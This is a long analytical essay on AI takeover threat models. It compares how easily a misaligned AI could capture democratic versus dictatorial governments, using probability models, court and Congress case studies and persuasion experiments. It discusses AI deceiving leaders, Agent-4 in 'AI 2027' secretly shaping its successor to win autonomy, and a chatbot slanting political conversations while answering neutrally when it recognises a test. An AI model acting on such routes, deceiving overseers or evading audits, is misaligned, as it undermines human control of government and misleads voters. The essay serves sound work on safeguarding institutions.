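In a dictatorship where one man decides everything, the AI's chance is 30 percent if he is as easy to capture as each democratic office. It might be 10 percent if he is well guarded, say because aides and rival security services check what the AI tells him. Because he decides alone, the chance of command is the same as the chance of blocking in each case.

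If an AI needs all five offices to command the democracy, it is about forty times less likely to do so than to command the well-guarded ruler. It is about eight times more likely to be able to block action in the democracy than to command that ruler. But an AI that held the presidency, the civil service and the court might be able to ignore the legislature, and if three offices are enough for command, it is more likely to command the democracy than the well-guarded ruler.

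### When the offices fail together

The figure of 0.24 percent depends on independence. Suppose instead that all five offices use the same AI model, and that with probability 0.2 a hidden flaw in it lets the AI capture all of them at once. To keep each office's overall risk at 0.3, we set its risk from other causes at 0.125, since 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3. The chance of capturing all five is then

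0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125⁵ = 0.20,

and the chance of capturing at least one is

0.2 + 0.8 × (1 − 0.875⁵) = 0.59.

| What the AI needs | Independent offices | Offices with a shared cause of failure |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 0.24 percent | 20 percent |
| Any three | 16 percent | 21 percent |
| Any one | 83 percent | 59 percent |

Each office is as safe as before, so an inspector who examined them one at a time would find nothing wrong. But the chance of capturing all five has risen about eightyfold and is now twice the chance of capturing the well-guarded ruler. Even if the shared cause had a probability of only 1 percent, the chance of capturing all five would be about 1.2 percent, five times what it is with independent offices.

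Offices that use the same model tend to fail together, which makes blocking less likely. Giving each office a different model would therefore make it harder for an AI to command the government but easier for it to block government action. That is probably worthwhile, unless the AI only needs the government to leave it alone.

Correlated failure can hurt a dictator too. If the aides and security services who check the AI's advice for him all rely on the same model, his risk may rise from 10 percent back towards 30.

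### Do different AI models make the same mistakes?

Giving each office a different model helps only if the models fail differently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this with the answers of 349 language models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions from another. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time on the first set and 60 percent of the time on the second. If they had picked wrong answers at random, they would have agreed 12.7 percent of the time on the first set and a third of the time on the second.

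Models from the same company were somewhat more alike. In the first set, they agreed 6.6 percentage points more often, after adjusting for other differences. But more accurate models also tended to make the same mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A government that bought the best model from each of five companies would therefore get less independence than it might expect.

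Kim and colleagues also had 20 models score 60 CVs for 30 jobs, and simulated a labour market in which firms interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms had ranked people independently and at random, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3 percent, of applicants would have got no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20 percent got none. Some of them may have been unsuitable for the job, which would explain part of the gap. But the calculation has the same form as the one for five offices, and assuming independence gave an answer about sixty times too low.

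A ministry might also buy a second AI to check the first. In the study, models that graded other models tended to overrate those less accurate than themselves, especially ones from the same company, because they marked shared mistakes as correct.

These findings concern wrong answers, and two models that make the same mistake about chemistry don't necessarily share a hidden goal. The models also date from 2025 or earlier. People make correlated mistakes too, although Kim and colleagues cite work by Wenger and Kenett which found that different models' responses to creative tasks resemble each other much more than people's do. The study is a good reason not to believe the 0.24 percent figure, but we can't use it to work out the right one.

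### How few companies supply the models

Offices are more likely to fail for the same reason if they buy AI from the same few companies, and there are few suppliers. IT Brew's *The federal government keeps making AI partnerships. Now what?* (2026) names six companies behind the models on USAi: Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google.

The US military has a similar list for its most sensitive work. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026), the Pentagon announced agreements on 1 May 2026 with eight companies to deploy AI on its classified networks: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX. Eight companies does not mean eight independent models, since Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle also run other companies' models on their cloud services. Martin (2026), in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants,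 but not Anthropic*, names only OpenAI, Google and SpaceX as bringing top-tier models.

The evidence from civilian agencies is less clear. Of the 3,611 uses of AI in the federal inventory, 102 ran on a version of Microsoft's Copilot and 25 named Anthropic's Claude, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). These are small shares, but many of the other uses don't involve chatbots. The inventory also leaves out the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, where capture would probably do the most harm.

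Businesses depend on much the same companies. SaaStr's *Who's Winning Enterprise AI Now* reports a March 2026 survey of about 500 respondents, in which 56 percent used OpenAI's models and planned to continue, compared with 48 percent for Claude and 40 percent for Google's Gemini. The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast* describes the market as an oligopoly and reports another survey, of 100 executives at very large companies, in which OpenAI received about 56 percent of spending on models. The venture capital firm behind that survey invests in OpenAI.

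The percentages in the March survey add up to more than 100, so many businesses evidently use more than one supplier. This protects them less than it seems to. A company that uses Claude to write software and Gemini to read contracts has no second model checking either job. A government could make the same mistake by giving each ministry a different model and never using one model to check another.

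Nobody can calculate from these market shares how likely several offices are to fail together. The concentration also occurs in authoritarian states, as when Chinese local governments rushed to install DeepSeek.

### Does a failed attempt end the matter?

An AI might try again after failing. If it makes 100 independent attempts, each with a 0.24 percent chance of capturing all five offices, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.00243)¹⁰⁰, or about 22 percent. Against the well-guarded ruler, the chance of at least one success would exceed 22 percent by the third attempt.

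This assumes that after each failure the AI loses every office it has captured. If it keeps them instead, the chance that it holds all five is 40 percent after five rounds and 87 percent after ten, compared with 41 percent and 65 percent for capturing the well-guarded ruler. Over a long period, then, separate offices protect a democracy only if somebody keeps finding and repairing the ones that have been captured.

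A failed attempt could also lead the government to shut the AI out for good. Suppose each failure has a one in ten chance of doing so, and the AI otherwise starts over. The AI would then have a 2.4 percent chance of eventually capturing the five independent offices and a 53 percent chance of eventually capturing the well-guarded ruler.

It's hard to say whether a dictatorship or a democracy would be more likely to shut out a misaligned AI. A dictator who caught an AI deceiving him could immediately ban it from every ministry. But he might keep the deception secret to avoid looking foolish, so nobody else would learn from it. In a democracy, one office could publicly warn the others but might not be able to make them act.

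The US health department switched off Claude after Trump's order banning it, but resumed using it after the court blocked the order. In October 2026 the department said it planned to give Anthropic a contract without competition because only Claude could meet its needs. FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* quotes Jessica Tillipman, an expert on government contracts, who read this as an admission that the department depended on Claude.

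A second article, FedScoop's *HHS sole-source award to Anthropic continues to raise questions*, however, contains evidence that the department may have found Claude convenient rather than indispensable. David Timm, a government contracts lawyer, noted that the department had been "able to muddle through" during the ban, presumably with other models. The new contract is also meant to last only six months.

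The Pentagon may be in a harder position. In *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, Toh and Mullins (2026) wrote in late October that it was still unclear whether the military had found an adequate replacement for Anthropic's models. They cited press reports that the military was struggling to remove Claude from critical systems. Both disputes were about a company's terms of use. Officials who believed an AI was trying to capture their department would presumably move faster, but they would have to replace the same systems.

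### What the model leaves out

All the probabilities are invented. Nobody knows whether an AI's chance of capturing a supreme court is 0.3 or 0.003, so the results are useful only for comparing one arrangement with another.

An AI would also choose its targets. If the five probabilities were 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, their average would still be 0.3, but the chance of capturing all five offices would fall by half, to 0.12 percent. An AI that only wanted to block could target the weakest office alone, with a 50 percent chance of success and no risk of discovery in the other four. The best-guarded office therefore does the most to prevent command, but how easily an AI could block depends largely on the worst-guarded one.

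What happens in one office can change the AI's chances in the others. If the AI started with an office that handled staff records, and what it learned by capturing that office raised its chance in each of the other four to 0.5, it would capture all five with probability 0.3 × 0.5⁴, or 1.9 percent. That is nearly eight times the figure for independent offices. If the first office caught the AI and warned the others, its chance in those offices might fall to almost nothing.

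Each attempt could be more likely to work if many are made at once. Chin and colleagues point out that a missile defence system that can shoot down any one missile may fail against a thousand. If an AI arranged a thousand suspicious contracts, an audit office that can investigate one a week might miss nearly all of them.

A count of offices also doesn't show what each office can do alone. *Veto players in presidential regimes* (2009), a computer simulation of policymaking, finds that a president's power to issue decrees is a key factor in how stable policy is, while the number of parties has mixed effects. An AI that captures a president who can rule by decree may not need the other four offices for quite some time.

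### A dictatorship with three centres of power

In many dictatorships, more than one person or body holds power. Suppose an AI could capture a well-guarded ruler with probability 0.1, and his security chief and the party leadership with probability 0.3 each, all independently. If the ruler decides alone, as in a personalist regime, the AI has a 10 percent chance of gaining command. If he needs the agreement of the other two, as he might in a strong party-based regime, the chance is 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.9 percent. That is much closer to the democracy's 0.24 percent than to the 10 percent for a personalist regime.

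The party-based regime would also share the democracy's weakness. If any of the three could refuse, the chance of blocking would be 56 percent (1 − 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7), compared with 10 percent for the ruler who decides alone.

A powerful security chief can also make it easier for an AI to take command. If he controls what the ruler hears, as Sejanus did with Tiberius, the AI can succeed by capturing either man. With a 10 percent chance of capturing the ruler and an independent 30 percent chance of capturing the chief, its chance of taking command is 1 − 0.9 × 0.7, or 37 percent, nearly four times its chance against a ruler without such a subordinate. A second powerful person protects a regime when the AI must instead capture both him and the ruler.

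Dictatorships also tend to fail Madison's condition, because the ruler often appoints the people who are supposed to check him. Suppose an AI that had captured the ruler could get him to replace the security chief and the party leaders with people it recommended, and that it had a 0.8 chance of gaining control of each office this way. The chance of holding all three would be at least 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 6.4 percent, about seven times the figure for independent offices. A captured president could similarly replace his own appointees in the civil service, but he could not dismiss the legislature and choose a new one.

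## Courts, legislatures and federal division of power

Harari told Spotmedia that the media, major corporations and non-governmental organisations might also resist an AI that controlled the American president. In *Nexus* he asks, presumably rhetorically, how the algorithm would deal with a filibuster in the Senate. For most purposes, an AI that controlled the president could act without the Senate.

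### What a filibuster stops

Ending debate on most bills in the US Senate takes the votes of 60 of its 100 members, so 41 senators can block a bill. An AI that needed a law putting it in charge of federal pension payments would have to win over a majority of the House and, in most years, senators from both parties, which would be very hard to do quietly.

Without a new law, a US president can sign executive orders, tell agencies which software to use and command the armed forces. The president's nominees need only a simple majority in the Senate, which ended the 60-vote rule for most nominations in 2013 and for Supreme Court nominations in 2017.

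Once the AI held a position in government, the filibuster would help it stay there. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that after that month's elections the Democrats had 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House. If all of them supported a law to remove the AI, they would need four Republican senators to end a filibuster. If the president vetoed the law, they would need eleven Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives to override the veto. An AI that had won over the president could therefore keep its position with the votes of 34 senators.

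Rivalry among legislators can also slow them down. Lau and colleagues cite a report that some incoming House committee leaders were lobbying against a special panel on AI to protect their own committees' authority. Madison wanted politicians to guard their powers jealously against the president, but these leaders were guarding theirs against other legislators. At a meeting of lawyers in California, a federal chief judge asked whether Congress's "inability to pass laws" would leave AI to the courts, according to Law360's *Federal Bar Discussion Looks At Courts' Role In Regulating AI*.

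A misaligned AI could also gain influence over a legislature by drafting its laws. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre in Brazil unanimously passed an ordinance about water meters. The councillor who proposed it then revealed that ChatGPT had written it. The ordinance was harmless, and the councillor had asked for it, but his colleagues had approved it without knowing that an AI wrote it.

### Refusing money, and getting around the refusal

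Congress also controls federal spending, which should be a quicker check than legislation because Congress only has to refuse. In early 2019 it gave President Trump $1.375 billion of the $5.7 billion he had requested for barriers on the Mexican border. He then declared a national emergency and took billions more from military budgets. Both chambers voted to end the emergency, but he vetoed their resolution, and the House fell short of the two-thirds majority needed to override the veto.

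The National Emergencies Act of 1976 originally let the two chambers of Congress end an emergency by resolution, without the president's agreement. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that such resolutions could not bind the executive, and two years later Congress changed the act to give the president a veto. South Korea's constitution gives its president no such veto, so Yoon had to lift martial law once a majority of the assembly had voted against it.

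A president who declares an emergency gains access to more than a hundred powers under American federal law. These powers would be useful to an AI like the one in Harari's story about the prime minister, which warns of a crisis that nobody else can see. The president decides whether there is an emergency, and judges rarely question that decision. Even when judges limit how he uses the powers, they may take a long time to do so. Trump began imposing tariffs under an emergency law in February 2025, and the Supreme Court did not rule until February 2026 that the law did not authorise them.

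An executive can also weaken an office by not requesting its funding. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau must request its budget from the Federal Reserve, and in 2025 it announced that it would stop doing so. Several states sued that December, and a court in Oregon ruled the following September that the director must seek the money, according to Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026). If an AI persuaded a president to do the same to an office that was investigating it, the investigators might leave for other jobs during a similar nine-month lawsuit.

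### What a court needs before it can act

An American federal court cannot investigate the government on its own initiative. Somebody has to sue and show that the government has harmed them or is about to. In February 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a secret surveillance programme because the lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who brought it could not show that the government was monitoring them. Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance began that June. The victims of a hidden capture would find it even harder to show harm, since they might not suspect that there was anything to challenge.

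A court also needs reliable evidence, much of which the executive holds, and it needs the executive to obey its orders. The US marshals who enforce federal court orders belong to the Justice Department, which answers to the president. Most officials comply, but an AI that wrote their instructions could make compliance slow and partial without anyone openly defying a judge.

A plaintiff who wins a case against a law may protect only himself. In September 2026 a judge in Montana ruled that a state law against election deepfakes probably violated a former lawmaker's right to free speech. She stopped the state from enforcing it against him and his political group, but declined to block it for everyone. She cited a recent Supreme Court decision that limits how far such orders can reach, according to Yellowstone Public Radio's *Judge rules against enforcing AI labeling in political mailer lawsuit*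 (2026). People can still bring class actions on behalf of a large group, though these take more work.

Judges tend to be most reluctant to overrule military decisions, where capture would do the most damage. When Anthropic asked for an emergency suspension of its designation as a supply chain risk, the federal appeals court in Washington refused, citing deference to military decisions during the conflict with Iran. Mondaq's *Anthropic Prevails On Claims In The Northern District Of California* contrasts this with the California ruling in the company's favour. Such deference would give a president who wanted to protect an AI from the courts a good reason to put it in the Pentagon.

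AI companies also fight regulation in court. In July 2026 xAI sued to stop Minnesota from enforcing a ban on technology that creates realistic nude images from pictures of people. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Justice Department supported the company. Courts can act quickly in such cases, as the dates in AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* show. The judge rejected xAI's request for a temporary order two days after receiving it, and rejected a longer-lasting injunction five weeks later, partly because the company had waited nearly three months to sue. xAI appealed the same day.

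### A human test of speed

Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) on his first day back in office in January 2025, and it soon sought access to federal data systems. The resulting lawsuits show how courts respond when a small group with the president's support gains access to government computers.

In the first big case, 19 state attorneys general sued on 7 February over DOGE's access to the Treasury's payment systems, and a judge in New York blocked that access early the next morning. DOGE's staff had already been in the systems by then. The Treasury later admitted that it had mistakenly given one of them, Marko Elez, the ability to change data in one payment system as well as read it. By the end of May, the court had allowed several staff members to regain access after training and vetting.

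The case about the Social Security Administration, which holds records on nearly every American, took longer. Two unions and an organisation for retired people brought it.

| Date in 2025 | What happened | Days since the lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| 21 February | The unions and the retirees' organisation sue | 0 |
| 20 March | A judge in Maryland temporarily blocks DOGE's access to personal data | 27 |
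| 17 April | She replaces the temporary order with a preliminary injunction | 55 |
| 30 April | The appeals court votes 9 to 6 to leave the injunction in place | 68 |
| 6 June | The Supreme Court lets DOGE have access while the case continues | 105 |

The lower courts therefore restricted access for 11 weeks. That August, the agency's chief data officer, Charles Borges, alleged that DOGE staff had copied a database covering more than 300 million people to a cloud server without proper security checks. The agency said it knew of no breach. In January 2026 the Justice Department told the court that some of the agency's earlier statements had been wrong. DOGE staff had shared data through an outside server in March 2025, before the judge's first order, and the agency could not determine exactly what they had put there.

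The speed of these rulings is encouraging, but the orders could not undo copying that had already happened. An AI could copy a database or the passwords to a payment system in much less than 27 days. The judge also had to rely on statements from the agency that turned out to be false, even though humans had made the mistakes and other humans were free to report them.

DOGE is an imperfect guide to how courts would treat a misaligned AI. DOGE was a public project with famous leaders, so its opponents knew whom to sue, whereas an AI working in secret might face no lawsuit. But the Supreme Court accepted that DOGE's staff needed the records for work the government had given them, and it would presumably have been far less willing to grant access to a program that nobody had authorised. If the AI acted through a president it had deceived, however, government lawyers could defend its access with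 much the same arguments they used for DOGE.

### States with their own police and records

A president cannot dismiss a state's governor, its police or the people who run its elections. States also hold their own data, which can be better protection than an injunction. The Trump administration had to ask for records from a state-managed database of commercial drivers, whereas DOGE's staff could look for Social Security records inside the federal government. According to Crowell & Moring, a federal court in Virginia blocked the administration in September 2026 from accessing the driver database and from cutting off more than $10 million in federal funding to punish the association that runs it.

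States control their soldiers less securely. Governors normally command the National Guard, but a president can take it over in some circumstances. In June 2025 Trump took command of thousands of California's Guard soldiers against the governor's wishes and sent them to Los Angeles. When he tried to deploy the Guard in Illinois that October, a federal judge blocked the deployment within days, and in December the Supreme Court refused to lift her order. Illinois avoided the deployment because the courts sided with it and the president complied.

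Dictatorships can be federations too, as Russia and the United Arab Emirates are. But in 2004 Vladimir Putin ended direct elections for Russia's regional governors and gave himself the power to nominate them. Russia restored the elections in 2012, with rules that let the authorities keep most serious opponents off the ballot. An AI that controlled the Russian president would probably meet little resistance from these governors.

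Many American state legislators work part-time and have few staff, so an AI might find a small state's government easier to influence than the federal government. It would not gain an army, but it might not need one if the state could offer something useful throughout the country, such as a company registration.

### Companies without people

In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), the law professor Lynn LoPucki argues that software could gain control of companies because governments compete to register them. LoPucki builds on work by Shawn Bayern, another law professor, who showed how the founder of an American limited liability company might write an agreement that binds the company to an algorithm's decisions and then withdraw, leaving it with no human members. The company could still own property, sign contracts and sue.

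LoPucki argues that it is close to impossible for any single government to regulate companies run by software effectively, and he gives four reasons. First, the law in most countries lets an algorithm have exclusive control of most kinds of company, generally because nobody thought to forbid it. Second, a company can quickly move its registration elsewhere. Third, governments often don't know who controls the companies they register. Fourth, governments want the business, so if one banned companies run by software, another would probably accept them.

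Wyoming has since provided some support for the last premise with a 2021 law for organisations run through blockchain software, which lets a company describe itself as "algorithmically managed". The third premise has also held up fairly well. Congress passed a law in 2021 requiring most small companies to tell the Treasury who really owned them, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States.

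The premise about exclusive control is weaker. Bayern's method relies on an unusual reading of company law, and some states' laws dissolve a company that has had no members for 90 days. Idaho and Utah have also barred legal personhood for AI. But an AI might not need a company without people, because it could pay someone to sign as the owner, and a registrar who never checks would not notice.

A company would give an AI money, a bank account and a way to hire lobbyists, but no authority over the state. LoPucki worried mainly about crime and terrorism, where he thought software-run companies would have the greatest advantage. He also thought countries would compete to register companies, as American states do, so an AI could also use an autocracy that registers shell companies for foreigners. Autocracies and democracies differ more in how they could stop such a company. A dictator can seize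 a suspicious company almost immediately, while an American prosecutor has to find out what it is and prove a case against the lawyers it pays to defend it. Federalism wouldn't prevent a national response, because Congress could require every state to identify the people behind each company.

### Who may regulate AI?

American states and the federal government disagree about who should regulate AI companies. Federal law can override state law (pre-emption), but at the beginning of December 2026, Congress had passed no law that did this for AI in general.

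On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Trump then turned to executive power, and in December 2025 he ordered the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also denied some broadband funding to states with "onerous" laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports both the vote and the order. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules already override conflicting state laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission had no authority to do this, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

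The administration has had some success without a court victory or a new federal law. Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker version in May 2026, before any judge had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. In Utah, a Republican bill would have required the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The White House wrote to a state senate leader that the bill was "unfixable", and it died in the senate after passing a House committee without dissent. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) also reports that the bill's sponsor, Doug Fiefia, later unseated a state senator. He told a conference in Washington that he plans to bring the bill back.

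The main proposal in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. The original version would stop states from adding their own requirements on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting for developers of the largest models. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would instead set minimum requirements and let states keep stricter rules. Obernolte had not agreed by the end of the month, according to Lau and colleagues. Townhall's *Governors Admit They Don't Understand AI* (2026) reports that he said a bipartisan law could still pass in 2026. If none passes, the question goes to a House with a large Democratic majority.

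The industry supports pre-emption, arguing that companies need one set of rules. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers of the Computer and Communications Industry Association warned at the Washington conference that conflicting state requirements would be hardest on small businesses. It also reports that Fiefia objected to an earlier proposal for a three-year pause on state laws, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

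The outcome of this debate affects the risk of an AI capturing the government, though none of these people was discussing that risk. If an AI had influence over the president and his party, state laws might be the only new rules it faced, and pre-emption would remove them. A strong federal law could still do more than a patchwork of weak state ones, for instance by requiring outside audits everywhere. Trahan's version looks better on both counts, since the states could still act if the federal rules proved too weak. Its weakness is that somebody, probably a judge, would have to decide which state rules count as stricter.

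### Six systems and their overseers

*From Democracies to Autocracies*, a study of government AI in six countries, is a useful check on the claim that divided control makes AI easier to supervise. It followed one system in each country through ten stages, from the original idea to present use. The researchers expected the features that enable abuse to differ a lot between democracies and autocracies, but found no clear pattern.

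Central control weakened oversight. Sfera, a face-recognition payment system in the Moscow metro, also helped police identify protesters. Russia's law restricting the use of biometric data exempts law enforcement. Israel's military used a system called Lavender to recommend targets in Gaza. Analysts were supposed to verify its recommendations but spent about 20 seconds on each, according to investigators.

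The American system is the most fragmented. Flock Safety, a private company, supplies licence-plate cameras in more than 6,000 cities. Businesses, homeowners' associations and local police use them under different rules. Some states limit what their police may share with federal agencies, but the agencies have got around these limits through informal arrangements with local users. Police officers have to record why they search the data, but often write something too vague for an auditor to check. Flock cannot detect when a user abuses the system, and no single authority could easily dismantle the network.

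American policing is divided among thousands of forces, but many of them have put their data into one company's network. A misaligned AI inside that network could learn where millions of drivers go without dealing with each force separately. Each force might still be free to refuse to cooperate, but only if it knew what the AI was doing.

The comparison is weaker evidence about whether checks work than its result suggests, because the researchers deliberately looked for features that enable abuse and left the ones that prevent it for later work. It also covers only six systems, one per country, and every case concerns misuse by humans. Amsterdam's SlimmeCheck, which looked for welfare fraud, is the only one that officials are known to have formally shut down, after audits found it was biased. Outside experts evaluated SlimmeCheck and the British police's face-recognition vans, while information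 about oversight of the Chinese, Russian and Israeli systems is scarce. This is modest evidence in favour of democracies, though the Israeli case shows that their advantage doesn't extend to every part of a democratic government.

### Leaders who take the checks apart

An AI might not have to defeat the checks on a president who is already removing them. In *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016), the political scientist Nancy Bermeo argues that classic military coups have become rarer, while "executive aggrandizement" has become more common, in which an elected leader weakens the checks on his power one at a time, usually by legal means such as new laws, referendums and court appointments. Turkey is one of her main examples. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's party came to power there in 2002. It used a referendum in 2010 to change how the country chose its senior judges, and another in 2017 to give the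 presidency much greater powers.

This process would suit an AI that advised an ambitious leader. Each step benefits the leader, so he would need little persuasion, and observers would see ordinary political ambition. By the end, the AI would be advising something close to a personalist ruler, in the kind of regime that Harari thinks easiest to capture, without having had to capture a working democracy first. But the process took Erdoğan about 15 years, and an AI would have to keep its influence and its secret throughout.

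V-Dem, a research institute in Sweden that rates countries' political systems, reclassified the United States from a liberal democracy to an electoral democracy in its *Democracy Report 2026*. By V-Dem's definitions, both kinds hold free and fair elections, but a liberal democracy also has courts and a legislature that effectively constrain the executive. A country can therefore remain a democracy while losing much of what Harari's list relies on.

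The number of formal checks seems to be a poor guide to how well a democracy resists capture. New Zealand has one legislative chamber and no states, and its courts cannot strike down an act of parliament. An AI that controlled the leaders of its governing party would face far fewer formal obstacles than one that controlled an American president. Yet New Zealand has long been among the world's most stable democracies. That may be because its leaders have been less inclined to abuse their position, which protects against human ambition but not obviously against an AI that deceives well-meaning people.

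### The capture in "AI 2027"

*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors, describes an AI that gains power in the United States without defeating any of the bodies on Harari's list. A fictional company, OpenBrain, finds signs that its most advanced system, Agent-4, is working against it. A whistleblower tells the press, but a joint committee of company executives and government officials votes 6 to 4 to keep using the system, largely because its members fear that China will overtake them.

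Agent-4 secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals. Agent-5 wins over the committee and other leaders mainly by being extremely useful. It gives good advice and appears loyal, and officials who worry about China see it as their best hope of winning. They gradually give it more autonomy, until no human can take it back. In a second ending, the committee votes to slow down and things go better for the humans.

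The project in the story needs no new law, so nobody has to break a filibuster. Congress issues subpoenas after the leak, but ten people make the decision, by a vote of six to four. If one of the six had changed sides, the vote would have been a tie. In this part of the story, about as few people need to be persuaded in a democracy as in the dictatorship in Harari's argument.

The story is fiction, and its writers chose how the committee would vote, but they had reasons for leaving out so much of the government. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to build superintelligence would push a state to work quickly and in secret, and so without public input. It adds that a system powerful enough to give one country a decisive military advantage would also give its controllers unprecedented power at home. Congress cannot easily refuse money to a project that private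 investors fund, and people cannot sue over a secret project they don't know about.

The real United States has already produced some resistance that the *AI 2027* scenario lacks. In June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue both OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. In September its attorney general asked the court to bar the company from developing new models without safety guardrails, according to Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*. Florida's Republican leaders did this even though a Republican president wanted lighter regulation. In the scenario, a state prosecutor could have tried the same thing after the leak, and a judge might have acted within days. The prosecutor would have had much less chance if the whistleblower had kept quiet.

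## Voters, campaigns and the press

Democracies let anyone try to influence an election. A misaligned AI could argue with voters, write a candidate's speeches, raise money, lobby legislators or feed stories to journalists, all things that people ordinarily do. These methods would be much less useful in a dictatorship, where the public doesn't choose the ruler and the state usually controls the news.

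The argument that a democracy's openness makes it easier to capture has three premises: voters decide who governs, an AI can change how they vote, and a government that wins with an AI's help will then do what the AI wants. The first is true by definition, and experiments now show that AI can change some people's political opinions. It is much less clear that the winner would obey the AI.

### Chatbots against debaters and canvassers

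Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, used chatbots to try to change people's minds during real campaigns. About two months before the 2024 American presidential election, they randomly matched some 2,300 people with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Each person exchanged three rounds of messages with the chatbot, and rated their preference on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, report that the conversations moved people two or three points towards the chatbot's candidate, and estimate that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point.

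The researchers ran similar experiments in Canada and Poland, and another in Massachusetts, where about 500 people discussed a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Opinions in Massachusetts moved by ten points or more. This may be because few voters had thought much about psychedelics, while nearly everyone already had an opinion about Trump. If so, an AI would be most persuasive on subjects that voters have barely considered, such as how a government audits its software.

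*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, describes much larger experiments in Britain. Nearly 77,000 adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by almost 12 percentage points. Vargiu and Nai report that the most persuasive combination of settings could move opinions by an estimated 16 points on average, and 26 points among people who initially disagreed.

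Models were more persuasive when instructed to supply facts and evidence than when instructed to tell stories or appeal to moral values. Giving a model personal information about the user increased persuasion by less than one point. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that messages tailored to the reader were not clearly more persuasive than generic ones. Keeping personal data away from an AI would therefore probably not protect voters much.

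The settings that made the models in the British study more persuasive also made them less accurate. David Rand, a senior author of both the British and the American papers, warned that even arguments built on accurate claims can mislead by leaving things out (quoted in AIhub, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction*, 2026).

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000, but the AI still moved opinions 4.6 points more than they did. It beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. In a separate test, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity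 for years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, while the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write and how fast. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to short messages at human speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. It might therefore be less persuasive when lobbying a senator in person than in a text chat. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. Whether they thought their partner had made things up had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were false.

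### How many conversations would it take?

About a third of the effect in the American experiment remained after a month, as did 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect in the British one. In September 2026 Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted their participants again, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. When participants in the charity experiment received another £1, the AI had no detectable effect on how much they gave.

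An AI that wanted to decide an election would have to time its conversations with voters well or repeat them. Suppose 40 million people vote and the AI's candidate is 2 percentage points, or 800,000 votes, behind. Just over 400,000 people would have to switch. If one conversation in 50 switches a vote, the AI needs about 20 million conversations, enough to reach half of all voters. The one-in-50 rate is an assumption, because a two-point shift on an opinion scale doesn't convert directly into 2 percent of votes. It may also be too high, since the researchers paid people to take part and the policy conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, while an unpaid voter at home could quit sooner.

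Hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, some of them about politics. A misaligned model behind a popular chatbot could slightly slant a very large number of conversations for months before an election. Outsiders could test for a slant by asking the chatbot the same political questions thousands of times, but the test would fail if the model recognised it and answered neutrally.

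### Rival campaigns with rival AIs

If every campaign uses persuasive AI, the effects may largely cancel out, though none of these experiments had two AIs argue with the same voter. The American results suggest that the two sides would not balance exactly. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points, while the pro-Trump chatbot moved Harris voters by 1.51, according to the health website The Doctor Will See You Now.

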